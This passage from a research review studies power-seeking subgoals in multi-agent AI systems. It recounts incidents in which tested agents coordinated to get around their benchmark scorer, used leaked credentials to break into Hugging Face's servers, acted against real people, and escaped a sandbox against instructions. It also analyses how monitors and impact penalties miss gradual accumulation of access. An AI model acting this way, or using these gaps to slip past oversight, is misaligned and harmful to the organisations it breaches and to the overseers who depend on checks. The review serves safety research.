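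Missed cases matter even more when the true rate is low. Azarm and colleagues found no errors in the unflagged tasks they reviewed and assumed none in the rest. If 1% of the 2,749 unflagged tasks were real cases that the judge missed, the total would rise from 40 to about 67. They confirmed that the judge caught every run in which the prompt told the model to seek power, but such behavior is easier to spot than an extra permission that an agent quietly leaves in place.

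### Orchestrators and their subagents

The behaviors tested so far might change when one model sets the subgoals and others carry them out. Several studies from 2026 score these roles separately, but none tests whether the model setting the subgoals seeks resources or avoids shutdown on its own initiative.

Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security*, come closest to the right design. They gave GPT-4o harmful requests, either as a single agent or as an orchestrator with executors based on the same model, and recorded whether each refusal came during planning or execution. On web-browsing tasks, the single agent refused 75% of requests at the planning stage and completed 10%. With one executor, the orchestrator refused 94% and the system completed 5%. With four specialists, each limited to one type of browser action, planning refusals fell to 45%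 and completed requests rose to 31%. The effect of a separate planning level on safety therefore depends a great deal on how finely it divides the work.

In the paper's main example, each specialist received an instruction too narrow to reveal the purpose of the whole request. This resembles the information hiding that Dayan and Hinton built into their feudal system. In the budget task, an executor told only to move 500 credits could not know that finance had not approved the transfer.

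An orchestrator also decides which subagent gets the work. Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) studied this choice in *Trust the Brand, Lose Control*, using 16 systems built from eight orchestrator models and three harnesses (the software that connects models to tools and to each other). The orchestrator could not change files itself, so every consequential action went through one of four subagents. One subagent had a harmful private goal, and the other three served the user.

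Each subagent had a label, which could show whether it belonged to the same model family as the orchestrator. With these labels reversed, the orchestrator obtained the harmful subagent's advice in 75% of tasks, up from 26%, and that advice governed the system's actions in 25% of tasks, up from 18%. In the paper's worked examples, the set of models behind the labels also changed, so the labels may not explain the whole difference.

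Even when another subagent's evidence contradicted the harmful advice, the orchestrator followed the advice in 72% of cases, averaged over the systems. This matters for efforts to make a hierarchy safe by reviewing its subgoals, because a harmless subgoal can be carried out harmfully. In one task, the user wanted to free disk space, and the subagent given that subgoal ran a script that deleted every cache directory. A reviewer would also have to check which subagent carries out a subgoal and with what permissions.

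Mao and colleagues planted the harmful goals, so the study doesn't show how often subagents develop such goals on their own. When the planted goal was to gain authority, its harm spread through the system in 24% of the affected tasks, compared with 29% when the subagent carried out the scenario's attack.

An orchestrator may also choose a bad subgoal because a subagent gave it false information. In *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent* (2026), Claude Opus 5 delegated reading to the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. In one kind of attack, the system accepted 20 of 180 forged facts, close to the 22 that Haiku accepted alone. An orchestrator that receives a forged report of a budget about to run out might acquire credits it doesn't need.

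The plan is also an incomplete record of what happens. In *OptAgent* (2026), a system for managing buildings, specialist models followed the orchestrator's plan in 83% of test cases, and departed from it more often when they were larger than the orchestrator. An audit of the plans alone would miss any harmful departures in the other 17%.

*Auditing Agent Harness Safety* (2026) reports more violations of safety boundaries in multi-agent systems than in single agents. But its rules on sharing information and communicating apply only to multi-agent systems, so single agents had fewer rules to break.

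### Reading the current subgoal from inside a model

Even a single agent that both plans and acts may represent its current subgoal separately from the actions that carry it out. In *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) looked for such a representation in Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B, an open coding model. Each prompt listed two to four operations, such as checking a list for palindromes, for the model to program in order. The researchers wanted to know whether the next operation was readable before the model began to write it.

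Researchers found 122 attention heads, components that bring information from earlier text to the current position, whose combined output encodes the next operation. They read this output by adding it to a separate run of the same model, which then described the operation in words. The descriptions were right about 60% of the time when the output came from the end of the previous line of code, and over 90% of the time when it came from just after the new line's indentation, three tokens before the operation.

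Further experiments showed that this signal influences what the model does. When Sen Sharma and colleagues copied it from a Python program into a C++ program, the model usually wrote the same operation in C++. When they changed which task description a broader set of 250 heads could read, the model switched to the other task's next operation about 94% of the time. This suggests that the model keeps rereading the instructions and comparing them with what it has written, rather than storing a subgoal and carrying it forward.

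This method could eventually help reveal an instrumental subgoal that an agent doesn't mention, but the study is far from showing this. The prompts listed the subgoals, so the model never had to invent one. Outside programming, the method identified the rule behind a set of examples only 36% of the time. Preventing the 122 heads from reading the task also left the model's performance largely intact, because other heads could supply the information. A monitor that read only those heads might therefore miss a subgoal that reached the output another way.

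### The same model with and without a planner

The tests support the claim that some recent models sometimes break a rule to take a resource or get around a control, mainly when they can't finish the task otherwise. They seldom do so when an approved method works, and some models almost never do so at all. The results can be explained without a stable drive for power, but they don't rule one out in newer models or longer tasks.

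Nobody appears to have published the comparison that would extend this claim to hierarchies, which is the same model on the same tasks with and without a separate planning level. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) makes such a comparison for success and cost, and finds that a planner modestly helps weaker models. It doesn't measure safety. The tasks from *Instrumental Choices* could fill the gap with four arrangements, which are a proposal here and not a published design:

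1. One agent does the tasks, as in the original study.
2. One agent writes a full plan before it acts.
3. An orchestrator without tools gives orders to an executor based on the same model, which sees only its current order.
4. The same pair works with an executor that can also read the policy and the overall task.

Comparing the first two would show the effect of planning ahead, and comparing the second and third would show the effect of separating the planner from the executor. Comparing the third and fourth would show how much depends on what the executor knows.

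Each run needs two scores, one for whether the orchestrator ordered the shortcut and one for whether the executor took it. If the executor took a shortcut that the orchestrator ordered, the shortcut came from the planning level. If the executor took it without an order, the orchestrator's plan would show no violation even though the system had broken the rule.

The number of runs needed depends on how common the shortcut is. At the average rate in *Instrumental Choices* with the official route blocked, about 95 runs per arrangement would usually be enough to detect a doubling of that rate. With the official route open, it would take about 1,200. Testing for convergence would also require offering the same optional resource, such as spare credits, in every task.

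## What incidents with deployed and tested agents show

The office tasks in *Instrumental Choices* were short, and each agent worked alone. A much longer case arose by accident in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing formed an unplanned group, spent days looking for a way around their evaluation, and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. There was no control group, but investigators could read the agents' reasoning and their messages to each other. These records help show whether the agents sought access as a step toward their task, and which of them chose that step.

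### The attack on Hugging Face

Starting on July 7, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must attack a piece of software through one specified weakness and retrieve a hidden string, called the flag, as proof. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another, but they all downloaded software through the same service, and on July 8 some began using it to leave messages.

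Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted roughly 1,200 agents on the resulting message board by July 13, which had sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack. About 95% of those ran on an unreleased research model, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, with its cyber safeguards switched off for the test. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. The three spent six days at OpenAI studying the records.

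Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. According to OpenAI's technical report, published the same day, no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board came from those 198. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as any other task. As in *Instrumental Choices*, rule-breaking was far more common when the official route was blocked.

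Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without carrying out the attack. But they had read the paper describing the benchmark and believed that an automated scorer would check how they had obtained the flag, so they spent days trying to get around that check. OpenAI ran no such check, and an agent could have passed by submitting the flag it already had. The agents' mistake resembles that of the planners in the section on world models, which sometimes followed shortcuts that existed only in their models.

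### Who chose the subgoals

The agents on the board had no designated manager. OpenAI trains its models to launch subagents and delegate to them through a collaboration tool, but these agents had separate tasks and met as peers outside that tool.

Within a day, some agents were managing others. The agent that had founded the board was working on an impossible task. When a newcomer arrived with the same task and a much larger budget, the founder sent it a file of notes so that it could take over the research. The newcomer reasoned, "We should build [a way to delegate], not own everything", and sent hundreds of assignments. Wijk and colleagues estimate that it sent about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active. Agents that accepted its assignments often passed parts of them on to others. In a random sample of 30 agents, 9 had at some point received work that originated with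 the newcomer. Because the sample is small, the true share could be anywhere from about 17% to 48%.

The attack on Hugging Face began less formally. The founder noticed a dataset there that it couldn't open, and asked whether anyone on the board had login credentials. Another agent, probably at the request of a third, searched for credentials and found some that users had accidentally made public. A day later, the same agent found a weakness in Hugging Face's systems, and hundreds of agents dropped other work to exploit it. New coordinators then divided up the attack. The original coordinator gave some orders but was not among the main organizers.

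Wijk and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol label the reasons that 100 agents gave for joining during the busiest hour. An agent could have several.

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials more broadly | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
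| An assignment or a division of labor | 25 |
| Resetting the software under attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Only a quarter mentioned an assignment or a division of labor. Most of the others seem to have read about the breakthrough on the board and decided for themselves it was worth pursuing. Peers therefore chose the broad subgoal of getting into Hugging Face, and coordinators chose many of the narrower subgoals below it. The labels are rough, because the investigators had no time to check them carefully and GPT-5.6 Sol was itself one of the models in the attack.

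This was a hierarchy of a kind, but its differences from the manager-executor loop limit the conclusions it supports. Unlike feudal executors, the agents on the board could read the overall plan, had tasks of their own, and could refuse or dispute orders. When one agent asked the board whether it should email the owner of a private dataset, a second vetoed the idea as social engineering, and the first complied. Another agent announced a risky step, allowed about 40 seconds for objections, and went ahead. Many of the agents also ran for days and planned for themselves throughout, so it is unclear from the incident whether a short-sighted executor would have limited the damage.

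It also can't show that coordinators made the agents more inclined to seek access. One event early on July 12 comes close to a natural experiment. Many of the agents stopped running at the same moment, probably because an outside process ended them. By then all eleven of the attack's most important coordinators were gone, and activity fell sharply. But the attack had also lost many of its other agents and had found nothing useful about the scorer, which may also explain the drop.

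The incident shows that a system without a designed manager can develop several managers, and that they can assign subgoals such as finding credentials. An auditor who inspected only an official orchestrator's orders would have found none. The agents may still have learned to delegate from designed hierarchies. OpenAI trained the research model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents, and found that agents had already started using improvised message channels during training. It believes this behavior developed from training with the official collaboration tool.

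### Whether access was a means to the task

Accounts of the agents' aim differ. Fortune (2026) reported in July that they were looking for answers in Hugging Face's datasets, and OpenAI's technical report in August also said they were trying to find solutions online. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the main aim was to learn how the scorer worked. They judged this to be the main motive of around 60% of the agents that joined in the busiest hour, while roughly 30% mainly wanted solutions or other agents' records, but they found the two motives often hard to tell apart. On either account, the agents wanted access because they thought it would help them pass.

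Some of their later behavior fits this too. The original coordinator hoped that Hugging Face's systems were connected to the software its agents had to attack. When the agents it sent to look found no connection, it seemed to lose interest. However, its transcript ends soon afterward, so it may have run out of budget. After Hugging Face locked the agents out on July 13, one of the remaining agents posted on the board that its route no longer worked, and others waited to see whether access would return.

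Many agents also collected access without a clear idea of how the attack would help, and just hoped to find something worth sharing. This part of the incident looks most like a convergent subgoal, because such access could serve many purposes. A plainer explanation is that an agent with a large budget and no working plan loses little by exploring. A test of convergence also requires varying the final goal, which this incident doesn't do. The board discussed at most about 213 different tasks, if 93% of them came from the 198 unsolved ones, but every agent wanted to pass the same benchmark and believed it faced the same scorer, so it isn't surprising that they all became interested in that scorer.

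Agents put other aims ahead of self-preservation, the first item on most lists of convergent subgoals, surprisingly often. Some of the group's experiments were likely to ruin the run of whichever agent tried them. The coordinator appointed recruiters to find agents that had little budget left and persuade them to volunteer. One agent with a very large budget also agreed, reasoning that its utility was "maybe already near zero" because it believed the scorer would disqualify it anyway. Another agent weighed a risky experiment against its own chance of passing and called it off. We would expect both decisions if these agents valued staying in operation mainly as a means to something else. But agents also took risks to help the group, a motive that arguments about self-preservation usually leave out.

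The agents gained far more power over Hugging Face than they could have needed to pass a benchmark, including administrator-level access to part of its computing infrastructure. They mostly used it to search for information and gain further access. One agent decided on ethical grounds not to restart or delete Hugging Face's machines, though it kept using credentials it had no right to use. The clearest case of other people losing access to a resource came before the attack, on July 4, when heavy agent activity crashed OpenAI's own software service, apparently as a side effect.

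### Two smaller cases

From July 25 to 28, the UK government's AI Security Institute ran into a similar problem while testing agents on cybersecurity challenges. In 10 of 122 runs, an agent took unsanctioned actions against real people or organizations on the internet, 19 in total. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* adds that the runs covered seven models. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions across nine runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. The overall rate of about 8% is therefore not the rate for any particular model. If the seven models had equal shares of the runs, Mythos 5 would have taken unsanctioned actions in about half of its runs.

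The Institute had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber safeguards, so they didn't have to break out of anything. Their actions included sending harmful files to real people and leaving behind accounts and materials that later agents could reuse. Although the accounts look like resources, the agents may not have left them for that purpose. In its technical paper, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, the Institute says that the attempts failed and that it knows of no resulting harm. It is also unsure how far the model in the most serious case recognized that it was dealing with real people. An agent that thinks it is still in an exercise may be pursuing its assigned task without realizing that it has done anything wrong. The Institute describes a single agent acting in each of the ten runs, so these cases involve no separate planning level.

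OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes several incidents with an internal model built to work for long periods. In one, OpenAI asked the model to work on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and to post its results only to Slack, the chat service the company uses. The contest's instructions say to submit results on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model followed the contest's instructions, spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, and posted its results on GitHub. Earlier models had given up when the sandbox blocked them. OpenAI soon closed the post, but at least six later record entries cited it. Because of this and similar incidents, OpenAI paused internal access to the model and later restored it with added monitoring.

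Getting out of the sandbox was clearly an instrumental subgoal, since the model couldn't post to GitHub without it. But the model was supposed to post there under one of its two sets of instructions. Its mistake was to follow the wrong set, and we can explain that without assuming that it preferred freedom of action. OpenAI also found that its models became worse at remembering instructions over long runs, so the model may have forgotten the Slack rule rather than decided to override it.

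### What incident reports leave open

Reports like these begin with something that went wrong, so they are a poor source of base rates. Of the 533 agents active on the board as the attack on Hugging Face took off, more than 90% joined the attack. OpenAI launched "tens of thousands" of agents in all, and if that means at least 20,000, at most 3.5% of them joined. Neither figure measures how willing a typical agent is to break into a company, because most of the agents never found the board, and those that did were far more likely than the rest to have an impossible task. OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to use the board when they were allowed to reason for longer. A rate can be calculated from the Institute's 122 runs, but it applies only to cybersecurity challenges with the safeguards off.

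The reports also can't show what the same agents would have done with another goal. The tasks in all three cases rewarded technical skill, and two specifically called for attacks on software. An agent managing a parcel depot might never have looked for credentials. OpenAI later changed the conditions, but not the goal, in a new evaluation based on ExploitGym. It found that models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and supporting software OpenAI uses in its products. This result comes from the company whose models caused the incident, and OpenAI calls part of the work preliminary. If the result holds up, it is evidence against a fixed drive for access that appears in every setting.

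An agent's written reason for an action may not be what caused it. OpenAI found that, in training runs that contributed to the research model, agents had earned reward after using access they weren't supposed to have. One took administrator control of its machine to set the time on a social media post, because its task required a particular time and the website had no way to enter it. An agent with this history might probe its surroundings out of habit and then write down a reason that fits. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigations to trace misbehavior to particular training runs and to ask whether agents would have gone further in other circumstances. The agreement between OpenAI and Wijk and colleagues covered neither.

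Researchers could easily test one of the stated reasons in a properly sealed copy of the evaluation. The agents said they needed to understand the scorer because it would check how they had obtained the flag. Researchers could truthfully tell half of the agents that it checks only the flag itself. If the stated reason was the real one, those agents should submit the flag and stop. If they kept collecting credentials, their wish to pass the benchmark would no longer explain why.

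## Judging sequences of subgoals that look harmless one by one

The agents that attacked Hugging Face gathered access over several days, one credential or weakness at a time. An overseer who checks each step separately can miss this kind of growth. Suppose the overseer accepts any subgoal that raises an agent's access by no more than 5%, where access could be credits, permissions or computers. If every subgoal raises it by 4%, each one passes, but after 20 subgoals the agent has 2.19 times its original access (1.04 to the power 20). If the overseer also limits total growth to 25% above the starting point, the agent exceeds that limit at the sixth step, when it has 1.27 times its original access.

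The second limit also flags legitimate work. A team building an online shop may start with one code repository and later need a test database, a payment account and a server, so a project that goes as planned could exceed 25% in its first week. The overseer could ask a person to approve each increase beyond the limit, then start counting from the new level. If access grew by 4% per step, 20 steps would require three approvals. Each approver would see a rise of about 27%, but three such rises double the agent's access. The approver therefore needs to know how much access has grown since the project began, as well as since the last approval.

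Researchers have tried two ways to account for a whole sequence: changing the agent's reward to discourage large changes, and having a separate monitor read the sequence. They tested single agents rather than a manager and an executor, and they did not measure steady growth in access like that in the example.

### Penalizing changes in ability

Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, presents a method called attainable utility preservation. The agent earns its normal reward for the task but pays a penalty when an action changes how well it could pursue other goals. The designer supplies these other goals as a set of auxiliary reward functions, which can be random. An agent that keeps its ability to pursue many random goals will probably also keep its ability to pursue the goal its designers should have given it. The new reward is

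R(s, a) − λ · Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

Here R(s, a) is the task reward for taking action a in state s, and ∅ is the action of doing nothing. Qᵢ(s, a) is the maximum discounted reward the agent could collect under auxiliary reward function i after taking action a in state s, and λ weights the penalty. Suppose there are two auxiliary reward functions, and the agent could collect 10 under each if it did nothing now. If it could collect 10 under one and 4 under the other after breaking a vase, the penalty is 6/20, or 0.3, before multiplying by λ.

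The formula uses the absolute difference, so it penalizes gaining ability as much as losing it. Turner chose this because an agent that escapes shutdown gains ability compared with one that lets the shutdown happen, and a penalty for losses alone would not discourage the escape. Like POWER, the penalty depends on what the agent could achieve under many reward functions, but it needs only a small sample of them.

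### Choosing what to compare with

The formula compares each action with doing nothing at that moment, which Turner calls the stepwise inaction baseline. A designer could instead compare the agent's present abilities with those it had at the start, or with those it would have now if it had never acted.

The table applies each baseline to the 4% example, using a calculation that is not from Turner. The calculation assumes that 4% more access raises the agent's ability to pursue every auxiliary goal by 4%, that the agent's access stays the same when it does nothing, and that the penalty is measured as a share of the agent's ability at the baseline.

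| Baseline | Penalty at step 1 | Penalty at step 6 | Penalty at step 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The start | 0.04 | 0.27 | 1.19 |
| Never having acted | 0.04 | 0.27 | 1.19 |
| Doing nothing now | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

With the stepwise baseline, the penalty for the twentieth step is no larger than for the first. Comparing with the previous state would give the same figures here. At Turner's default λ of 0.67, the penalty is 0.027 per step, so an agent that gains more than that from every step will take all 20. Before multiplying by λ, the 20 penalties total 0.80, while the penalty for gaining the same access all at once would be 1.19. With either of the other baselines, the penalty grows as access accumulates and continues to apply until the agent gives the access back.

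Those two baselines give different results when something other than the agent changes the world. If a company doubles every team's credits, comparing with the starting state penalizes the agent for the increase, but comparing with what would have happened if the agent had never acted doesn't, because the credits would have arrived anyway.

All of these baselines have a more basic problem. Q measures the best the agent could do from now on, including by gathering more access later. Suppose an auxiliary goal requires twice the access, and the agent could gather it in 20 steps. At the discount factor of 0.996 that Turner used, Q for that goal is already about 92% of what it would be if the agent had the access now. Gathering the access would therefore raise Q by only about 8%. To detect accumulation, a designer would have to measure what the agent can do with the access it already holds.

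The same problem appears in one of Turner's examples. An agent will be shut down unless it disables an off switch within two steps, and one auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for every step it stays on. If the agent does nothing at the first step, it can still disable the switch at the second. Under this goal, disabling the switch immediately is therefore worth 250 and waiting is worth 249, so the penalty before scaling is only 1. It would be 250 if disabling the switch were compared with actual shutdown. Turner's solution uses a model of the environment to compare what happens if the agent acts once and then does nothing for several steps with what happens if it does nothing throughout.

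### Results and limits of the penalty

Turner tested the method in five small grid worlds. In the first, the agent should avoid pushing a crate into a corner where it would stay stuck. In the second, it should avoid bumping into a person, and in the third, it should avoid disabling an off switch. In the fourth, it should rescue a vase from a conveyor belt without putting it back afterward. In the fifth, it should leave alone a pallet on its way to a person. The table shows which agents achieved the best outcome in each world.

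| Agent | Crate | Person | Off switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Stepwise baseline with lookahead | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Stepwise baseline without lookahead | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Compared with the start | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Compared with never having acted | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Penalty for losses only | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

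The agent whose outcomes were compared with the starting state stopped the pallet, because letting it arrive would have changed the world. The agent whose outcomes were compared with a world where it had never acted rescued the vase and collected its reward. It then put the vase back on the belt, because the vase would have broken if the agent had never acted. A software agent with this second baseline might finish a repair and then undo it.

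The only version that passed every test therefore uses the baseline that responds least to slow accumulation. The tests couldn't reveal this weakness because each had a single side effect to avoid and lasted at most 20 steps.

Another weakness of the stepwise baseline came up in a 2021 interview with Turner on the podcast AXRP. If an agent opens a door to leave a house, wind will blow in and break a vase unless the agent closes the door again. Once the door is open, the vase breaks if the agent does nothing, so the agent is penalized for saving it. Turner had no clean solution. The baseline also accounts for how people would respond to an action, which is useful, but it can't distinguish a person correcting the agent from wind blowing through a door.

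Turner also tested the method in SafeLife, a much larger game in which patterns of living cells grow and die. A single auxiliary reward function, learned from random exploration, was enough to reduce side effects. In one task, the agent caused 39% as much disturbance as an agent trained without the penalty and earned 111% as much reward. In another, it avoided only a quarter of the disturbance. When Turner made λ large, the agent stopped moving. The side-effect score counted damage to certain cells, so these results support using the method to prevent damage but are only indirect evidence that it would limit resource gathering.

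In the interview, Turner was no longer very optimistic about using the method on highly capable systems. Companies would face competitive pressure to allow their agents a little more impact each time, and the method does not address agents that learn a different goal from the one their reward specifies. The method also needs a safe version of doing nothing. An orchestrator that stops giving orders may leave forty subagents running, so its designers would have to decide what inaction means for the whole system.

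### Whether single steps carry enough information

A monitor can instead check an agent's actions and raise an alarm, without changing the agent's reward. OpenAI came to think that checking actions one at a time, the usual form of monitoring, was inadequate for agents that run for hours or days. It began monitoring whole sequences of actions and gave users more visibility and control before restoring limited access to the long-running model that had broken out of its sandbox. No one appears to have published an independent measurement of how well this monitoring works.

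In *Beyond Suspicious Steps*, He, Wang and Zhang (2026) tested how well single steps show that an agent is drifting from the user's task. Every action in their test runs used a legitimate tool, but some runs drifted. They scored the steps with nine measures, using three language models, and calculated how often a drifting example scored higher than a harmless one. Guessing would give 50%. The best combination reached 73%, and a measure of the model's uncertainty about the text stayed between 47% and 56%.

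A language model then scored complete runs on whether the agent stayed within its role, pursued the assigned goal and relied on evidence it actually had. These scores separated the drifting runs from the harmless ones 97% to 99% of the time. The runs were similar, but the second approach compared them with the task. That comparison matters for the 4% example because whether a new permission is excessive depends on what the user asked for.

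Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, found a similar pattern in ordinary mistakes. They collected 2,518 runs in software engineering, computer use and science, and human annotators looked for the first mistake in each. In about 43% of failed runs, the failure built up gradually, with no single turning point. In 84% of failed software and computer-use runs, the last step looked correct.

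Mistakes also came in clusters. In software engineering, a step was wrong 3% of the time after a correct step and 40% of the time after a wrong one. In computer use, the figures were 5% and 58%. A monitor that takes recent mistakes into account can therefore judge the next step better than one that looks at each step alone. These were mostly failures of competence, though, and an agent that succeeds in accumulating access may make no such mistakes.

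### Two ways to judge a whole run

He and colleagues built a monitor that works while the agent is running:

1. Before the run, a language model lists what the task requires and what evidence would show that each requirement has been met.
2. After each step, the language model describes the step by filling in fixed fields, such as whether the action fits the agent's role.
3. Fixed formulas turn these fields into scores for how far the agent has moved from its role, goal and evidence, and combine them into one number, u.
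4. The monitor updates a running total and raises an alarm if u or the total is too high.

The running total at step t is sₜ = c · sₜ₋₁ + uₜ, where uₜ is the deviation at that step and c is the share of the previous total carried over. If c were 0.9, a steady deviation of 0.04 per step would bring the total to 0.35 after 20 steps and never push it above 0.40. If c were 1, the total would be 0.80 after 20 steps and would keep growing. A higher c therefore makes a steady deviation easier to detect, but it also lets small deviations in a long, harmless run add up.

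In *TRACE*, Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026) judge the sequence only once it is complete. One part of their system compresses the sequence into 16 learned vectors, and another reads the full text together with these vectors and classifies the sequence as safe or unsafe. They argue that a monitor that updates its memory during the run may discard an early clue before its importance is clear. But a verdict on a completed run comes too late to stop it. People also can't read the vectors, much as they can't read a world-model planner's latent subgoals without a decoder.

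In a test with increasingly long texts, TRACE's safety rate fell from about 79% to 76%, while the rate for MAGE, an earlier monitor that keeps a running text memory, fell from 78% to 55%. The test put the most relevant paragraphs first, so it measured how well the monitors handle added text, but not how well they connect clues scattered in their natural order.

### Detection and false alarms

The papers report results differently, so the counts below are calculated from their published percentages. A false alarm is an alarm about a run that the researchers labeled safe, harmless or correct. TRACE and MAGE both used the language model Qwen3-4B.

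| Monitor or judge | What it had to catch | Caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues, with Qwen3.5-9B | Drift from a desktop task | 23 of 24 (96%) | 1 of 24 (4%) |
| He and colleagues, with Qwen3.5-9B | Incomplete or surplus work on a desktop task | 19 of 31 (61%) | 1 of 24 (4%) |
| TRACE | Unsafe runs | 116 of 150 (77%) | 12 of 209 (6%) |
| MAGE | Unsafe runs | 103 of 150 (69%) | 14 of 209 (7%) |
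| GPT-5.5 | Software runs with a mistake | 251 of 306 (82%) | 161 of 294 (55%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Software runs with a mistake | 97 of 306 (32%) | 50 of 294 (17%) |

The first row is the most encouraging, and results were similar in financial and medical tasks. But He and colleagues built the drifting runs themselves, using types of drift that match the scores their monitor calculates. The set was small, with 80 harmless runs, 81 drifting ones and 87 with work that looked consistent but was incomplete, poorly supported or unnecessary. There was one false alarm in 24 runs, so the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 21%.

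Even if the monitor really does flag just 4% of runs without drift, these false alarms would be a burden if drift is rare. Suppose one run in 100 drifts. In 10,000 runs, the monitor would catch about 96 of the 100 drifting runs and flag about 412 of the other 9,900, so fewer than one alarm in five would be real. The test runs also averaged only about eight steps. If false alarms occur independently and at the same rate per step, a harmless run of 200 steps has roughly a two-in-three chance of causing a false alarm.

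The second type of problem was much harder to catch outside desktop tasks. On a computer desktop, the monitor can often tell from the screen that the task is complete, so further actions stand out. When the task is to read financial filings or medical records, careful checking looks much like unnecessary work. Across all combinations of task and model, the median F1 score was 18%. (F1 combines the share of problems caught with the share of alarms that are correct, and 100% is perfect.)

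Giving a monitor more of the record didn't solve this. He and colleagues adapted earlier monitors that read one step, three steps or the complete record, and all scored near zero on this second type. Another monitor caught many of these cases but flagged 97% of harmless runs. He and colleagues also paired unchanged harmless runs with descriptions of other tasks. Their monitor gave nearly all of these runs higher scores, so it was comparing the actions with the task and not just reacting to unusual actions.

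The last two rows of the table come from Rahman and colleagues, who asked six leading language models whether a run contained a mistake and where the first one was. GPT-5.5 flagged more than half of the correct software runs, while Claude Opus 4.6 missed about two-thirds of those with a mistake. The researchers call detecting a mistake much easier than locating it, but flagging every software run would have given an F1 score of 68%, higher than five of the six models scored.

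No model found the exact first mistake in more than a third of the software or computer-use runs. Rahman and colleagues trained a small model called Scout to locate mistakes, and it did so better than the much larger models. To avoid rewarding a judge that accepts every step, they multiplied its accuracy on correct steps by its accuracy on incorrect steps. Such a judge would score 0.5 if the two were averaged, but scores 0 when they are multiplied.

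When Scout chose the best of several completed attempts on a set of computer tasks, the success rate was 90%, compared with 82% for single attempts by Claude Opus 4.6. This suggests that Scout can judge finished work, but it doesn't show that Scout can stop a harmful attempt. Identifying the first mistake also helps little in the 43% of failures that have no turning point, which are the ones most like slow accumulation.

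### The plan, the record and the result

An overseer can examine the manager's plan before execution, the running record of its subgoals, or the resulting state of the world. Nobody appears to have compared all three on the same agent, so the discussion below combines the results above with the 4% example.

Checking the plan is the only way to prevent the first harmful step. Hong and colleagues included a benchmark of artificial runs in which actions are judged before they happen. TRACE, using Qwen3-4B, caught 89% of the risky actions, and 94% of its alarms were correct. However, many managers plan only a few steps ahead before planning again. The robot arm in *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* plans two macro-actions at a time. If each raised access by 4%, every plan would show a rise of about 8%, and none would show the doubling. A plan of five subgoals would show only 22%.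 The overseer therefore has to add what the agent has already gained to the gain in the current plan. Executors may also depart from the plan, as they sometimes did in *OptAgent*.

A running record of subgoals includes every change of plan, so an overseer can add up the growth in access from the beginning. But the record lists only orders, so it may omit access that an executor gained without one, and it may include orders that failed. If ten agents share a project and each raises its own access by 20%, no single record shows a rise above 25%. Their combined access has also grown by 20%, and it could be much larger than any one of them needs. The overseer needs a total for the whole project that doesn't restart with each new session or subagent.

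Records also leave out facts that determine whether an action is safe. In one of TRACE's errors, a user asked an agent to speed up an assembly line and the agent did so. The benchmark labels this unsafe, but the record gave no maximum safe speed. TRACE also made the opposite error by flagging an agent that only read and described a malicious file at the user's request.

The state of the world is the most direct evidence of accumulation. An overseer who counts an agent's credits, permissions, accounts and running programs at the start and again after 20 steps will find that the total has grown to 2.19 times the original, however the manager described its subgoals. *Instrumental Choices* used similar checks in its office tests. But the count covers only what the overseer thought to include, misses access that the agent used and gave back between checks, and can't show whether the task justified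 the increase.

Some harmful actions don't increase an agent's access. Rahman and colleagues found 65 unsafe actions in their runs, three-quarters of them irreversible, and some occurred in runs that passed their final test. One agent ran out of disk space and deleted the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long experiment. Counting the agent's resources would have shown only an increase in free space.

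When access grows slowly, the overseer can use all three kinds of evidence together. At the sixth step of the example, the count shows that access has risen by 27%, the record shows which orders contributed, and the plan shows what the manager plans to do next. A person who also knows the task can then decide whether the project needs more access. This works because most of the growth is still to come. An alarm after the experiment was deleted would have been too late. Preventing the deletion would have required either a check before the action or a hard limit on the subgoals available to the manager.

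## Restricting which subgoals a planner may choose

Limiting the subgoal space can stop a manager from ordering something harmful, such as the deletion of a directory, while a monitor has to catch the order before it is carried out. But the limit only covers harms that the designer foresaw, and most of the tests below involve robots that must avoid walls and marked hazard zones.

### Five kinds of restriction

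| Restriction | What people specify in advance | What the system learns |
|---|---|---|
| List of approved skills | Engineers write or approve every skill | Which skill to use when |
| Program that governs the manager | Programmers write the rules for choosing a subgoal | How to carry out each subgoal |
| Distance limit | Designers set a number of steps, k | Which subgoals lie within k steps |
| Learned cost | Designers decide what counts as a violation and how many to allow | Which subgoals are likely to lead to violations |
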